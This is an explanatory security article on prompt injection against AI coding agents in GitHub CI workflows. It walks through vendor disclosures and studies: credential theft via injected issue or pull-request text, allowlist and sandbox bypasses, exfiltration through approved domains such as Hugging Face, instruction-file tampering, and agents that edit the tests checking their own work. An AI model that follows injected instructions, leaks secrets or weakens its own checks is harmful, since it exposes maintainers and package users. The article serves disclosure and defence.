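Novee distinguishes the folder-trust fault from prompt injection. In a report quoted by The Hacker News, Novee wrote that an outsider could force malicious content "to load as Gemini configuration". Commands then ran directly on the host before the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain its actions, had started. The CVE record also places the fault in the software that launches the sandbox. The attack did not depend on persuading the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

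To exploit the allowlist fault, an attacker needed the model to follow their instruction and the harness to then run a command that the maintainer had ruled out. Google fixed the harness. A model can still be tricked by an instruction in an issue, but it should now be able to run only the permitted commands.

Instruction-file injection is harder to classify. The harness chooses which copy of the file to load, and the model then follows it, as it was trained to do with project guidance. More training against prompt injection may not help much, because the model would have to disregard a source it should normally follow. The problem seems easier to fix in the harness or the workflow, by loading the instruction file only from a branch that outsiders can't change.

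The right response to a new vulnerability depends on whether the harness or the model failed. A faulty harness needs an update, even if the maintainer switches to a stronger model. If the model failed, an update may reduce the risk, but the maintainer should also consider what the agent could do the next time an injection succeeds.

### What the repair leaves to maintainers

Google's fix leaves the decision about trust to whoever writes the workflow. According to Gemini CLI's current manual page, *Trusted Folders*, an unattended run can bypass the trust check with a command-line option or an environment variable. In the advisory, Google told maintainers to set the variable, but said those whose workflows handle untrusted input should first read its guidance on hardening the workflow.

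This is a weak point in the repair. A maintainer whose workflow stops working after the update may set the variable without reading the guidance, and the workflow would then trust a stranger's folder again.

The manual describes the folder-trust feature as off by default, whereas the advisory describes explicit trust as a requirement for all unattended runs, so maintainers should check how their own version behaves. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment variables, connects to no external tool servers and stops approving tools automatically. The manual doesn't list `GEMINI.md` among the things ignored, so maintainers shouldn't assume that folder trust also keeps out a stranger's plain-language instructions.

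### Pillar's finding in Google's own repositories

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Pillar found the allowlist fault. One of Pillar's scanners flagged a workflow in the repository of Google's Draco project that used Gemini to label new issues. Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, the issue's text went straight into the prompt, and the agent ran in auto-approve mode. Pillar opened an issue containing hidden instructions, and the agent published some of the job's credentials in that issue's text. Pillar blanked the text and told Google, which dealt with the problem in less than a day.

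Pillar found the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories, including the one for Gemini CLI. Aikido had demonstrated an attack on an issue-sorting workflow from that repository in 2025, and Google had fixed it at the time. Pillar traced the wider spread to Google's example workflows and best-practices page, which other projects had copied. Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on April 17, the day after Pillar's first report, and released the repaired software a week later.

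Pillar also claims that an outsider could have taken over the Gemini CLI repository completely and shipped malicious code to its users. The evidence is good but indirect. Pillar copied two of the repository's workflows into its own organisation and, starting from an injected instruction, managed to change the main branch there. It had relaxed the labelling agent's instructions in the copy to test what an attacker could do after a successful injection. Lisichkin argues that prompts are not a reliable barrier, and the live result on Draco supports that. But Pillar's test doesn't show how often the original prompt would have stopped an injection.

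Lisichkin adds that an enforced allowlist is only as safe as the commands it allows. If one of them can read any file on the runner, an injected instruction can still make the agent run it.

### How agents' settings look in public repositories

The Gemini advisory concerned settings that an outsider brings in, but the settings a project has already accepted also affect how much damage an injection can do. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined agent configuration in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. The paper uses "harness" to mean this configuration, including instruction files, permissions and the tools an agent may start.

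Of the repositories, 2,660 were assembled setups with at least two kinds of component. The researchers looked in them for three risky kinds of declaration:

- In 260 setups (9.8%), the configuration started a tool server, a program that supplies an agent with extra tools, without fixing its version. Among the 1,063 setups that configured any such server, the share was 24.5%.
- In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as anything run through a shell or an interpreter.
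- In 101 setups (3.8%), a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions and sometimes scripts, came with broad approval to use tools.

At least one of these was present in 409 setups (15.4%). Review gives less protection when a tool server's version isn't pinned. The maintainers may have checked the server when they adopted it, but the pipeline can later download a different version without any change to the repository.

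The figures are not an estimate of how many CI pipelines are vulnerable. Kapner and colleagues found their repositories through topics, curated lists and marketplaces that favour projects advertising agent tools, and left out 1,633 candidates that had only instruction files. They measured what the files declare, so they can't tell whether an agent ever used a broad permission or whether a stranger could have reached it.

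Such scans need care because a wrong assumption about permissions can produce false findings. The team's scanner had counted broad permission for the file-search command `find` as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs, but Claude Code's manual excludes those uses from the approval. The program the team wrote to check the scanner contained the same error, and correcting it removed 62 findings.

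### Judgement manipulation

If the date library's maintainers rely on an agent to review pull requests, an outsider may only want to make the agent miss a bad change rather than obtain the pipeline's credentials. The outsider can attempt this judgement manipulation through the pull request's description, but an instruction file is a more natural place because projects use such files to tell reviewers what to look for.

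Suppose a pull request adds a security hole to the date library and also edits `AGENTS.md`. The harness loads the edited file, so the agent reviews the change by standards that the pull request's author supplied. The agent may apply those standards carefully and honestly and still leave the hole out of its review. It can see the right code, but the outsider has changed what counts as a problem. In the attack on merging that Choi and colleagues demonstrated, by contrast, the agent had false information about which code it was reviewing.

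A malicious edit to a reviewing agent's instructions can be hard to tell from a legitimate one, because maintainers often ask the agent to ignore matters of style or accept an unusual design they chose on purpose. The agent can follow the malicious edit without using a forbidden tool or revealing a secret, so its log may show nothing unusual.

Judgement manipulation is also harder to measure than theft. Isbarov and colleagues could confirm most attacks by inspecting the repository afterwards, for example for a leaked credential. To confirm judgement manipulation, they had to decide whether a written review had missed the planted problem. They used a language model to score the reviews and then checked every reported verdict themselves.

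The harm depends on what happens after the review. If a maintainer reads the whole change regardless, the agent's approval does little harm. If the maintainer only reads changes that the agent flags, or a workflow merges whatever it approves, the outsider has in effect approved their own pull request. Maintainers can see the edited instruction file in the pull request's list of changed files, and they should read that edit as carefully as a change to a workflow.

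### Agents that change the checks on their own work

A similar problem can arise without an attacker. An agent asked to fix the leap-year bug might edit both the library's code and the workflow that tests it. Under `pull_request`, the edited workflow then checks the edited code. If the agent has removed a failing test from the workflow, the pull request passes.

Soualhi and Suleiman call this "circular verification failure" in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (October 2026). They searched two datasets, totaling 26,999 merged pull requests from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, for "dual-scope" pull requests, which change both a program's code and the infrastructure that builds, tests or deploys it.

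| | AIDev dataset | MOSAIC dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written pull requests | 21,855 | 2,570 |
| Dual-scope | 979 (4.48%) | 117 (4.55%) |
| Dual-scope ones that changed CI/CD files | 77% | 72% |
| Dual-scope ones merged without outside comment or review | 43.1% | 56.2% |

The last row comes from smaller samples of 687 and 80 pull requests, which the researchers matched with similar pull requests that changed only application code. The unreviewed dual-scope pull requests typically merged in about half an hour. In a comparable sample of 79 dual-scope pull requests by human developers, only 19.0% merged without comment or review.

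The study doesn't clearly show that maintainers review pipeline changes less often than other changes. In the larger dataset, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review when they touched infrastructure. In the smaller one they were less likely to, but with only 80 pairs the difference could be chance. The more consistent finding is that agents' pull requests are less likely than people's to get a visible review. Among contributors with no formal connection to the project, people's pull requests received an outside review 82.7% of the time and agents' 63.6%.

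"Without review" here means that no review is visible, so whoever merged the pull request may have read it without commenting. The data cover only merged pull requests from June and July 2025, when agents were much weaker and less common. The study didn't measure sabotage or count how many of the changes weakened a test. It shows that circular checking was possible, but not how often anything went wrong.

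Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access controls based on file paths, so that changes to the pipeline's files must meet stricter requirements than changes to the program. In a project that uses agents, the protected paths should include the agents' instruction files and settings as well as the workflows.

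## Which credentials can leak, and what could a thief do with them?

An agent that approves a bad pull request does its damage within one job. But a thief can use a stolen credential from another computer, and some credentials keep working for months after the job ends.

Maintainers can read the workflow file to find most of the credentials an agent might leak. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, Actions can read a stored secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it. The file doesn't show every credential, though, because GitHub creates the job token automatically and the checkout step can leave behind a credential that nobody meant to give the agent.

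| Credential | Usual lifetime | What it permits | What to do after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | Until the job ends, up to 6 hours on GitHub's runners or 24 hours on self-hosted ones | Whatever the workflow's permissions allow in one repository | Stop the job if it is still running, then check the repository for changes |
| Model provider's key | Usually until someone revokes it | Use of the provider's models on the project's account | Revoke the key at the provider and create a new one |
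| OIDC token | Minutes | Proof of the job's identity, which another service can exchange for access | Revoke any access the thief obtained with it |
| Cloud credentials | One job if they came through OIDC, otherwise until they expire or someone revokes them | Whatever the cloud role allows | Revoke them at the cloud provider and check what the role did |
| Package-publishing token | Up to 90 days on npm, the JavaScript package registry | Publishing new versions of the package | Revoke the token at the registry and check recent releases |

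Deleting the comment or log that contains a key isn't enough, because someone may already have copied the key. GitHub's *Secure use* tells maintainers to delete the log and rotate the secret, which means replacing it and disabling the old one.

### How far a short lifetime helps

The job token expires when the job ends, but *Compromised runners*, a page from GitHub's documentation, warns that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. If the workflow's permissions allow it, the attacker can change the repository's content, including its releases. Those changes remain after the token expires, so the maintainers still have to look for them.

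According to GitHub, most events caused by a job token don't start new workflow runs, which limits the damage a thief could do. If a thief used the date library's job token to push a malicious commit, the push wouldn't immediately start the workflow that publishes the package. But the rule exists to prevent endless loops and has exceptions, so maintainers shouldn't treat it as a security barrier. The commit would stay on the default branch, and the next ordinary merge would publish it unless somebody noticed it first.

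OIDC tokens expire even sooner. The example token in GitHub's manual expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. A thief who exchanges the token in time gets the same cloud access as the job, so the damage depends heavily on the cloud role's permissions. With a stored cloud password, the thief could also regain access the following week.

A model provider's key gives no access to the repository, but a thief can use it to run models at the project's expense until somebody revokes it. An organisation can share one key among many repositories, so a leak from a small, neglected one may force the organisation to replace the key for all of them. GitHub makes this easier by letting the organisation update the shared copy in one place.

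A publishing token can do more harm than the others because a thief can use it to reach the package's users. Attackers stole one from Cline in February 2026. GitHub, which owns npm, has since reduced what publishing tokens can do on npm. In December 2025 it had revoked npm's older "classic" tokens and limited the lifetime of tokens that can publish to 90 days, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

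An automated job can't complete two-factor authentication, which requires a person to confirm a login with a second device or code, so npm lets maintainers create tokens that skip this check. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), before July 31, 2026, a thief with such a token could take over the account, create new tokens and add another maintainer. Those actions now require a person to complete the check. Anyone investigating a leak from before that date should revoke the stolen token and also look for unfamiliar tokens and maintainers.

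The Hacker News (2026) reported a second planned change, under which these tokens will no longer be able to publish a release directly, only prepare one for a person to approve with two-factor authentication. An injected instruction could still make the agent prepare a malicious version of the date library, but the agent couldn't publish it without that approval.

### Why a leak needs no outside server

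Blocking connections to unfamiliar domains, a common defence against data theft, does little to stop a CI agent that can write to GitHub from leaking credentials. A reviewing agent posts comments, a coding agent makes commits, and the workflow keeps a log. On a public repository, outsiders can read all of these. An injected instruction can therefore get the agent to publish a credential in one of these places, where the attacker can read it.

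The domain filter can't block GitHub without stopping the agent from working. In a private repository, only people with access can read the comments and logs.

Even an approved outside domain can be unsafe. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. Claude Code had approved all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models, for its web-fetching tool. The agent could then request attacker-controlled pages without asking permission, even if the maintainer had restricted its tools. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) classifies the flaw as a way to leak data.

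GitHub tries to hide stored secrets in workflow logs, along with some other sensitive data such as npm tokens, GitHub tokens and database connection strings, according to its reference page. But GitHub warns that this redaction is not guaranteed, and a runner can only hide secrets that the current job uses. Maintainers should check the logs after a suspected leak even if they find nothing odd in the issue or pull request.

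In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested real workflow designs in private copies with fake secrets, and looked for those secrets in comments, commits, workflow outputs and outside requests. In all nine GitHub workflows they list as examples, an outsider's text led to credential theft. They recommend restricting both the agent's network access and the outputs an attacker can see. This takes more work from maintainers than a domain filter does, because they have to decide whether an agent that sorts issues needs to write comments.

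### The Comment and Control disclosure

Before that paper, Aonan Guan had used the same name for the attacks on Anthropic's, Google's and GitHub's agents that SecurityWeek reported. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), published on April 15, explains that Guan found the problem in Anthropic's tool first, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the other two. The name is a pun on "command and control", the servers attackers usually use to direct machines they have taken over, though these attacks didn't need one.

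Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review looks for security flaws in pull requests. When Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, the agent ran commands and published an Anthropic key and a job token as a security finding in its review. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan's original submission in October 2025 had shown only that the agent would run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also expose credentials, and Guan showed that it could.

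As Guan acknowledges, a pull request from a fork can expose secrets this way only if the project makes them available to such requests, for example through `pull_request_target`. GitHub's December 2026 block on that trigger should reduce the number of exposed public repositories.

The attack on Gemini CLI Action came through an issue, so the restriction on forks didn't apply. The researchers put instructions in the issue's title and comments, and the agent posted the Gemini key in a public comment.

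GitHub Copilot's agent works on issues that people assign to it and proposes its changes in a pull request. The attack required a second person to assign Copilot an issue without noticing the instructions hidden in it. The resulting pull request exposed four credentials, including GitHub tokens, despite Copilot's extra runtime protections.

| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
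| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | More tools than a security review needs |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | The same tools as before |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | A design that GitHub already knew could expose credentials |

The bounties are a poor guide to severity. Anthropic paid the least, although it rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10.

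The first two entries in the last column come from Guan's comments to SecurityWeek. Guan argued that the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle, because blocking one command leaves others that could do the same thing. This criticism of the design seems sound, since an agent that reviews code needs to read files but rarely needs an unrestricted shell. However, Guan had not tried a full attack on the repaired tool.

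Accounts of Google's response differ. Fendley and colleagues, including Guan, Liu and Zhong, wrote in May that Google had fixed a vulnerability of this kind in Gemini CLI Action. Guan had earlier told SecurityWeek that Google only added instructions to the prompt. Google separately fixed its command allowlist on April 24, which may explain the difference, but that explanation appears in neither account.

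All three results are demonstrations by researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* refers to vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild" but doesn't describe a real theft through any of these three agents.

### Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action

In June 2026, Microsoft published a case study of Claude Code Action, which is a different product from the security reviewer that Guan tested. A maintainer who has updated one may still need to update the other.

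Anthropic designed the action to remove credentials from the environment in which the agent's shell commands ran when a workflow let people without write access start the agent. Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool did not have the same protection. An injected instruction could make the agent use that tool to obtain the model provider's key, and potentially other credentials on the runner.

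Microsoft confirmed this in its lab with Anthropic's protection switched on. Claude is likely to refuse a plain request to reveal a key, and GitHub scans for recognisable credentials, but neither stopped the test. Microsoft's researchers had first let an AI model probe the action from outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's code and directing its work.

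Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128. The new version stops the file-reading tool from opening certain sensitive system files. The harness enforces the block, so it works even when an injection succeeds. But it blocks only one way to get the credentials, and projects that pin an older version don't have the fix.

The case study advises maintainers to follow the "Agents Rule of Two". Like the lethal trifecta, it has three conditions that should never all apply to one agent: untrusted input, tools that can reach secrets or sensitive systems, and tools that can change something or communicate externally.

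The date library's issue-sorting agent has to process untrusted input, so the maintainers must give up one of the other two properties. The agent can't run without the provider's key, but the rule covers that key only if one of the agent's tools can reach it. If none can, the agent may still be allowed to write labels. Microsoft's finding shows how easy this is to misjudge, because the shell appeared safe while another tool could reach the same key.

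Microsoft also recommends giving every token the fewest permissions it needs and creating a separate key for each workflow and environment. If one of those keys leaks, the maintainers know which workflow to investigate and can revoke the key without stopping the other workflows. They should monitor each key's use at the provider and, where possible, set alerts for new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls to services the workflow has never used. This monitoring may provide the first sign of a leak if the agent's output looked normal.

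Microsoft also suggests naming the untrusted material in the prompt and limiting the agent to one task, but only as an additional layer.

### Should the vendors have warned users?

Guan's main complaint about the response to Comment and Control was that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE or public advisory when the research came out. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and that, without an advisory, "those users may never know they are vulnerable". The Next Web added that without a CVE, vulnerability scanners can't flag the problem and security teams have nothing to track.

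Anthropic told Guan that the tool's limits were documented and that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its manual, *claude-code-security-review*, Anthropic warns that the action "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any outside contributor.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and saying it couldn't reproduce the attack. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation". Google accepted the Gemini report and paid for it, but neither Guan nor Lyons quotes Google on why there was no advisory. None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions.

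Anthropic's warning is clear, and a maintainer who followed it would be much safer, but it is less convincing as a substitute for an advisory. Anthropic updated that part of the manual after Guan's report, and people who had already installed the action had little reason to reread it. Following the warning also means not using the action on pull requests from people the maintainers don't know, for which a security review would be most useful. And Anthropic, not the maintainers, chose to run the reviewing agent without restricting its tools.

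GitHub's position has a similar weakness, because a developer who assigned an issue to Copilot probably didn't know about the limitation, even if GitHub's engineers had known about it for some time.

A better argument against using CVEs for prompt injection is that a record declaring one version "fixed" could give maintainers false confidence. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the fault. But The Next Web points out that prompt injection arises from how models behave, that the available fixes are only partial, and that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws.

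That argument doesn't cover everything the vendors changed. Anthropic, for example, blocked a specific command in a specific update. Even without a CVE, it could have published an advisory telling users to install the update and warning them that prompt injection remained possible.

Public advisories would also save researchers some of the work of finding everyone affected, because a private report can reach only the owners they have identified. Fendley and colleagues reported flaws to the developers of shared actions and, where applicable, to the owners of workflows that used them. They gave recipients 45 days to fix the flaws before publication. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

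The vendors have since been more open about some flaws. Google published an advisory on Gemini CLI, which OSV lists, nine days after Guan's disclosure, although it concerned different flaws. In June, after releasing several patches, Anthropic assigned a CVE to its flaw involving Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) links that CVE to research by Novee Security, which showed how an issue in Anthropic's own repository could lead to the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials. The CVE's official description covers only the approved domain, so a maintainer who reads it could miss that the researchers had been able to do much more.

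## Why have the agents' own permission checks failed?

Two checks in the harness are supposed to keep a stranger's issue away from a project's credentials. The caller check decides whether the account that started the run may use the agent. The tool check decides whether to carry out each request the model makes, such as running a command, opening a file or fetching a web page. Nobody is available during a CI run to approve a doubtful request, so the vendor or the maintainer has to decide in advance what is safe.

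Both checks are ordinary code. The caller check must correctly identify who is behind an account, and the tool check must predict what a line of text will do when another program receives it. If either check fails, the project depends on the model to refuse an injected instruction. Researchers found mistakes of both kinds in Claude Code during 2026, and a related one in a workflow that OpenAI ran.

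### Which accounts the check trusted

Claude Code Action normally required write access, but it made an exception for every GitHub App, regardless of the app's permissions. A GitHub App is an automated account through which a program works on repositories, and Anthropic's agent uses one. The exception looked reasonable because an administrator normally has to install an app before it can change anything in a project.

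*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explained why the exception was a mistake for public repositories. Anyone can register an app, and GitHub lets apps, like any user, open issues on public projects that never installed them. The account's name showed that it was automated, but the maintainers might not have chosen it.

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on January 16. The action has a "tag mode", in which people call the agent by mentioning it, and an "agent mode", in which the workflow supplies its own prompt. Tag mode already checked through GitHub whether the account belonged to a person. Anthropic added the same check to agent mode, so apps can no longer start either kind of run by default.

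Hardening against related problems took much longer. RyotaK bypassed some of the fixes, and Anthropic made several more rounds of changes between February and April. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities' severity at 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

The direct attack needed a workflow in agent mode that an outsider's issue or pull request could start, so RyotaK's statement that the fault could have compromised any repository using the action is too broad for that attack. It is more accurate for the indirect attack through Anthropic's own repository.

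### From a job's identity to write access

The workflow file that Anthropic's installer creates gives the job token permission only to read code, issues and pull requests. A maintainer who reads those lines could reasonably conclude that the agent can't change the project. But the file also lets the job request an OIDC token, and the action uses that permission to get a more powerful credential:

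1. The action asks GitHub for a signed statement of the job's identity.
2. It sends the statement to Anthropic's server, which verifies it.
3. The server returns a token for the Claude GitHub App, which can write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

The job has to hold the credentials for making the request to GitHub. RyotaK found that an injected instruction could get the agent to reveal them, and an outsider could then use them to repeat the exchange and receive the same write access. Anthropic's server would have verified that the statement about the job was genuine, but it couldn't have determined from the statement who was presenting it.

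The read-only permissions in the workflow file therefore limit the job token but not the app's token. A maintainer can avoid the token exchange by passing the job token to the action and omitting the permission to request an OIDC token. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues did this, although it had a different problem.

Anthropic also ran an agent-mode workflow in the repository that holds the action's source code. Someone who gained write access there could have put malicious code into the action, and other projects' pipelines would have downloaded it and run it with those projects' credentials. A project that pins the action to an exact commit would have kept running the old code, but the workflows RyotaK quotes, including Anthropic's, refer to the action as `v1`, a label that anyone with sufficient access to the repository can move to new code.

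RyotaK's article shows a test commit made through the vulnerability. RyotaK reports no malicious use of the mistake about apps, but says that attackers had exploited variants of the problem in the example workflow.

### Letting outsiders in on purpose

A workflow that sorts issues from the public has to relax its check on who can trigger it. Anthropic provides the `allowed_non_write_users` setting for this, and its example workflow used it to let everyone in. Many projects copied the example. Attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline in February 2026.

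Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and said to use it only with "extremely limited permissions", such as those for labelling issues. RyotaK argued that even this recommended use was unsafe. On GitHub, permission to label issues also allows editing and deleting them. The job also needs an Anthropic key to run. The action published a summary of each run on a public page, so an injected instruction could make the agent post a stolen credential there. Anthropic turned the summary off by default after RyotaK's report.

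The permission to edit issues could also undermine the caller check in another workflow. Suppose one of the date library's maintainers opens an issue and asks Claude to fix it. The check passes because the maintainer has write access. If an attacker with a stolen job token rewrites the issue before the agent fetches it, the agent works from the attacker's text in a run that the maintainer authorised.

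Anthropic's repair makes the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. This works only if the action uses the right cutoff time. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a fault that let a collaborator move the cutoff after a maintainer had authorised a run, so the agent accepted material created after the correct cutoff. Anthropic rated its severity 7.5. The collaborator needed GitHub's triage role, which lets someone manage issues but not change code or start Claude. A stranger couldn't have used the fault, but maintainers often give that role to volunteers they wouldn't trust with the code.

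### Commands that do more than the check expects

Maintainers and vendors usually approve a command because of its ordinary purpose. The date library's maintainers might let an agent run a command that displays an issue, because that seems harmless. RyotaK found that such a command could also send data from the job to an outside address. Anthropic put a small program in front of the command that accepts exactly one issue number and rejects everything else. This is a better fix than a list of forbidden addresses, because Anthropic doesn't have to foresee every bad one.

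Elad Meged of Novee Security, who had reported the folder-trust fault in Gemini CLI, found three similar faults in Claude Code and presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Meged tested each vendor's agent against the vendor's own repository with its default configuration, so the vendors couldn't blame a careless user.

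Published notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, explain how the fix for each Claude Code fault led to the next. In tag mode, Anthropic had approved a few Git commands in advance so that the agent could save its work, and it guarded them with 23 checks that looked for signs of a second command hidden in the text. But one of the approved commands had a documented option that could start another program. Using that option required none of those signs, so the command passed the checks and Git ran the program. On Anthropic's own repository, this exposed the job token, the Anthropic key and the workflow's other secrets.

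Anthropic then removed most shell commands from the action and listed the remaining ones individually. Meged next looked at two lists inside Claude Code. The harness automatically approved the more than 40 commands on the first list because they only read data. It confined the commands on the second, shorter list to the project's folder. A command that appeared only on the first list could therefore read files anywhere on the runner. Microsoft had found a similar gap in the file-reading tool.

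Anthropic at first replied that this fault was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it meant the product to withstand, because it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested to learn of a way to steal data. The reply is partly defensible, because reading a file does no harm if its contents can't leave the job. But Meged found that an option for reporting the agent's work could publish those contents in the run's summary. Anthropic closed that route but still let the agent read the files, so the protection now depended on the contents having no other way to leave the job.

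Researchers have found many more faults than those Meged reported. By June 2026, RyotaK alone had reported about 50 vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. Researchers may have examined Claude Code more closely than its competitors, so this count doesn't show that it is worse. But with so many found, the next release will probably have such faults too. RyotaK advises against giving outsiders access even to workflows that have no obvious way to leak data.

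### Destinations that looked safe

The remaining way out was CVE-2026-54316, the flaw that let Claude Code's web-fetching tool contact any page on Hugging Face without asking permission. Hugging Face was on Claude Code's list of about 98 approved sites, which was meant to let agents read documentation by themselves.

Approving a site for reading can let an agent leak secrets even if it only downloads pages and never uploads anything. Hugging Face counts downloads and shows the totals publicly, so an injected instruction could make the agent encode a secret in its choice of requests, and an outsider could read it from the totals.

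The CVE record at MITRE gives the flaw a severity score of only 6.0, partly because an attacker first has to get untrusted text to the agent. Anybody can do that in a workflow that sorts public issues. The score also covers the flaw in isolation, but Meged used it to complete an attack that Anthropic had interrupted by blocking the previous way to get data out. A maintainer who postponed the update because of the medium rating would have left attackers able to read files and get the contents out. CISA recorded no known exploitation when the record came out in June.

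Claude Code had an earlier, simpler fault in the same tool. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), a February advisory that rates the fault 7.1, describes how the tool decided whether an address belonged to a trusted domain by comparing only the beginning of the text. An attacker's domain could therefore pass as trusted, and the agent would contact it without asking.

The two faults need different fixes. Anthropic could correct the February one by parsing addresses properly, as web browsers do. Better parsing wouldn't have helped with Hugging Face, because Claude Code identified the domain correctly but wrongly treated everything on it as the work of one trustworthy publisher. To fix that, Anthropic has to approve something narrower than the whole site or ask permission again.

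### What one run leaves for the next

In OpenAI's case, the check on the agent's answer worked, but the agent could affect the next run in another way. OpenAI's workflow for handling duplicate issues ran Codex twice in one job. The first run read the stranger's issue and classified it. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and a second run applied the label, using a GitHub token the first run didn't have.

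This resembles the earlier advice to separate reading from writing and check the answer in between, but both runs worked in the same folder. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, OpenAI had given the first run no tools, yet it could evidently still leave an `AGENTS.md` file there. The second run loaded that file as project guidance, so it would start with a stranger's instructions even if the classification was valid.

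A stranger could supply an instruction file without opening a pull request. Loading instruction files only from a protected branch does not solve the problem, because a file that an earlier step wrote on the runner never passes through the branch. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added `AGENTS.md` to the files that Codex protects.

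Separate jobs can still share files through GitHub's cache, which saves them from one workflow run for later runs to reuse. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe an attack that started with a prompt injection in OpenAI's issue labeller, escaped from the sandbox and used the cache to work towards a backdoored release of Codex. The labeller's job had read-only permissions, but they protected OpenAI less than they appeared to.

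### Finding the mistaken assumption

Expert Insights summarises Meged's findings as one recurring fault, in which a product marks something as safe at one stage and a later component uses it with more authority than the original decision allowed. That description fits OpenAI's shared folder well, as it does the issue that somebody rewrites after the caller check. It fits the Git option and the misread web address less well, because there the check was wrong from the start. In all the cases, a check protects a project only if it correctly interprets the identity, command or destination it is given. Adding more checks doesn't help if they all misinterpret it in the same way, as Anthropic's 23 checks on Git commands did.

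Meged suggests finding such faults by listing everything the harness labels as safe, such as "read-only" commands or "approved" sites, then checking which component relies on each label and what that component can do. Maintainers should check the actual defaults, because the documentation may not mention what the harness treats as safe. This is good advice for security researchers but hard for the date library's volunteers to follow, because vendors build many of these decisions into the program instead of a configuration file.

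The volunteers can more easily apply the method to their own workflow. They can look for settings that admit outsiders or bots, check what each permitted command can do besides its usual job, and see whether a later step uses a folder or cache that an agent could have changed. Removing tools the agent doesn't need also leaves fewer commands and addresses for its harness to check incorrectly.

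## What happened to Cline in February 2026?

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers use as a code editor extension or as a command-line program installed from npm. On February 17, 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release a version of the command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. For seven weeks that winter, Cline had let an AI agent that could run shell commands answer issues from the public. Whoever stole the token most likely did so through that agent, although nobody has publicly confirmed this.

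### An unanswered report

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude Code Action whenever someone opened an issue, to investigate it and write a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the maintainers had set `allowed_non_write_users` to admit every GitHub user and let the agent run shell commands. The workflow also inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt. The PromptPwnd disclosure, also from December 2025, had described this kind of configuration.

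The security researcher Adnan Khan found the fault within days. To test it, Khan copied Cline's repository and ran the workflow there with a personal Anthropic key. According to Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), which gave the attack its name, Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were.

On January 1, Khan sent Cline a private report through GitHub and emailed the company's security address. Khan then wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8 and to the company's chief executive on January 18. Nobody replied to any of these messages. Khan sent a last email on February 7 and received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

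By then the agent had been open to strangers for 50 days, and Cline had received Khan's report 39 days earlier. The maintainers only had to delete a workflow to fix the problem, so the difficulty of the repair can't explain the delay. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

### How an agent with few permissions endangered releases

The agent's job token could read the repository and change issues, but it couldn't push code. The only stored secret in the workflow was the Anthropic key. Someone who reviewed only this workflow file might have concluded that an attacker could steal that key and vandalise issues, but not affect a release. Cline kept its publishing credentials in other workflows.

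Shell access made the job more dangerous than it looked from its permissions, because a stranger who could steer the agent could run commands on the runner. Cline now calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The job could also save files to GitHub's cache for later runs to load, so the commands could have lasting effects even though GitHub's own runners are temporary machines, which should have limited the harm.

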